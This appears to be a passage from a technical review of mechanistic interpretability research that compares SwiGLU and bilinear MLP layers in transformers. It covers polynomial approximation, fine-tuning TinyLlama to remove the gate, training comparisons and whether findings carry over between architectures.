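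The degree such a system needs depends on the range of inputs each polynomial has to cover. Fan and colleagues give a bound that grows in proportion to the range. For Swish, the best quadratic function has a maximum error of about 0.15 for inputs between −4 and 4, and about 0.47 between −8 and 8. They started from an error of 2⁻¹², or about 0.0002, which requires far more terms. They found no overall difference in input size between two collections of text, though some layers deviated. They still added safety margins, because a polynomial's error can grow without limit outside the expected range.

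This kind of approximation reproduces the model's behaviour but doesn't make it easier to interpret, because the layers become high-degree polynomials and the analyst has no eigenvectors to inspect. *FESC* partly avoids this problem by using a polynomial only near zero and replacing Swish with 0 or z further out. This is accurate but brings back the separate regions of input space that a bilinear layer was supposed to eliminate.

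### Removing the gate by fine-tuning

Another possibility is to change the model instead of approximating it. Swish belongs to a family of functions with a sharpness parameter β:

swish_β(z) = z/(1 + e^(−βz)) = z/2 + (z/2) tanh(βz/2).

Standard SwiGLU models use Swish with β = 1. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) points out that Swish becomes z/2 at β = 0, so the gated layer computes a plain product. Lowering β to zero therefore removes exactly the remainder that weight-based analysis misses. The factor of ½ can be absorbed into the output matrix P.

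Pearce and colleagues tried this on TinyLlama-1.1B, which had been trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β steadily from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of web text, then trained for another 280 million. Because this text differed from TinyLlama's original training data, they gave a second copy the same additional training without changing β. The bilinear version's final loss was about 0.05 higher than this control's, which corresponds to a perplexity about 5 percent higher.

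The gap is small for so little training. The 400 million tokens are one for every 7,500 in the original training, and the experiment needed only one GPU. The gap was still shrinking at the end, and Pearce and colleagues expect a longer run to close it further. They had the resources to try only one schedule.

Another schedule might work better, because a steady reduction in β shrinks the even part of Swish fastest near the end. At a gate reading of 4, the even part is 1.93 when β is 1, 1.52 when β is 0.5, and 0.39 when β is 0.1. For large readings like this, a fifth of the even part disappears in the final tenth of the reduction. That final tenth lasted only 12 million tokens in this experiment. Slowing down towards the end might give the model more time to adapt, although nobody appears to have tested this.

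A loss close to the original's shows that the converted model predicts text almost as well, but it doesn't show that the model's interaction matrices are readable. Pearce and colleagues did not report analyzing the converted model's weights. The model also still has softmax attention, so an exact description of each MLP layer would not extend to the whole network.

### Training bilinear models from the start

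The cleanest way to get an exact description is to train a model with bilinear layers from the start, but Shazeer found in 2020 that these layers performed slightly worse than SwiGLU, and later comparisons gave the same result.

Pearce and colleagues compared transformers with six layers and about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories.

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
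| Equal number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

With equal data, SwiGLU's loss was 0.016 lower, and it needed 6 percent fewer passes to match the bilinear model's final loss. With equal training time, the difference almost vanished because each step of the bilinear model was faster. The paper acknowledges that a better implementation of the gate could restore SwiGLU's advantage. Leading developers write highly optimised code, so the equal-data comparison is probably more relevant to them.

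In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026), Logan Riggs describes a larger comparison. He trained four models with about 500 million parameters on web text, combining SwiGLU or bilinear layers with softmax or bilinear attention, and recorded how much training each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference. Replacing softmax attention increased the training needed, and the model with both replacements needed about 4 percent more data.

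Riggs treats the 4 percent as a rough figure and estimates that bilinear attention could be anywhere from 15 percent worse to 10 percent better than softmax. Bilinear attention multiplies two attention patterns, so it needs a second set of query and key matrices, which gave those models 10 percent more parameters. Softmax attention ran much faster in practice because it had specialised code, but he compared the models as if each step took the same time. He also kept a non-polynomial normalisation of queries and keys, so even his most algebraic model was not entirely polynomial.

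The polynomial variants fell much further behind in smaller models, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. Riggs thinks this is because other programmers had tuned the training code's settings for softmax attention at that size, not because the variants improve with scale. Finding out would require a new search for good settings at several scales.

The two comparisons support a narrower claim than paper titles and summaries sometimes suggest. Replacing SwiGLU with a bilinear layer reduces performance only slightly in models of up to about 500 million parameters. Making an entire transformer polynomial reduces it more, by an uncertain amount. *Power-Softmax* (2024) describes polynomial language models with about 1.4 billion parameters, built to run on encrypted data. The paper does not fully evaluate how well these models generate text, and a polynomial model designed for encryption may not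 have quadratic layers that an analyst can break down into eigenvectors.

Training stability may be an obstacle at larger scales. *PowLU* traces SwiGLU's extreme values to its quadratic growth and proposes a slower-growing gate, which it tests in models of 7.9 billion and 124 billion parameters. A SwiGLU unit grows quadratically only when its gate reading is positive, while a bilinear unit does so for readings of either sign, so the problem might be worse in bilinear layers. The comparisons at 500 million parameters do not suggest serious instability, but they are too small to rule it out.

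### Whether findings carry over from a bilinear substitute

Researchers might find a readable circuit in a bilinear model that they converted from a SwiGLU model or trained on the same data. They would still have to show that the SwiGLU model computes the same thing in the same way.

Riggs describes a SwiGLU layer as a bilinear layer with a gate, and the two share important properties that an ordinary ReLU layer lacks. Both multiply two values computed from the input, so a unit can add its output vector to the result for some inputs and subtract it for others. This lets one direction represent two opposite meanings. In both, a unit's value can also grow faster than the input. A finding that depends only on these properties has a fair chance of holding for both architectures.

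Findings that depend on the sign of the gate are less likely to carry over. A bilinear substitute may need extra units to cancel responses at negative gate readings, which SwiGLU would suppress. The original SwiGLU model may also rely on weakly negative gate readings, which Gerstner and Schütze found to matter for some neurons. In their conditional enrichment neurons, a weakly negative reading makes the neuron weaken a direction it would otherwise strengthen.

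Experiments by Ge and colleagues show that similar performance is poor evidence of similar computation. Ge and colleagues trained models with a gate called MemGLU, which rises to a peak at a reading of 0.88 and then falls back towards zero. The MemGLU and SwiGLU models started from the same weights and were trained on the same data in the same order, and their losses differed by only about 0.1 percent. But in the 30-million-parameter models, readings above 0.88 accounted for 54.9 percent of the squared hidden values with SwiGLU and 8.6 percent with MemGLU.

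Ge and colleagues conclude that training adapts a model to whatever gate it has. MemGLU and bilinear layers differ from SwiGLU in different ways, so the result doesn't show how far a bilinear model would diverge from a SwiGLU one. But it means that researchers can't infer that two models share a mechanism because their losses are nearly equal. Total squared size is also a crude measure, and two models might use their gates differently while representing the same features.

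A converted model is probably a better substitute than one trained from scratch, since it begins with the original's weights and changes gradually. To test this, researchers could look for a circuit in the interaction matrices of the converted TinyLlama, identify the same input and output directions in the original, and check whether suppressing them has the predicted effect. They could also save copies of the model as β falls and check whether each hidden unit keeps responding to the same texts. Neither experiment appears to have been published.

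The closest precedent is an image classifier with a hidden labelling rule. People already knew the rule, so they could confirm what the bilinear substitute's eigenvector showed. With a language model, it is unclear whether the substitute agrees with the original.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues are more cautious about their own weight-based comparison of models, which they say excludes most leading architectures. Non-polynomial activation functions block the algebra, particularly for mechanisms that span several layers. They say this limitation would matter most if polynomial models performed worse, since developers would then have no incentive to adopt them. Even then, they argue, such models would be useful as test beds for interpretability methods. This defence is reasonable because researchers can check a new method against an exact answer before applying it where no such answer exists.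 However, results for polynomial models would not automatically hold for SwiGLU models.

The difference in scale adds to the uncertainty. Pearce and colleagues reported on the interaction matrices of bilinear models with up to 335 million parameters, and the converted TinyLlama has 1.1 billion. Researchers have already done neuron-level analysis on Qwen3 32B, which has SwiGLU layers and about 32 billion parameters.
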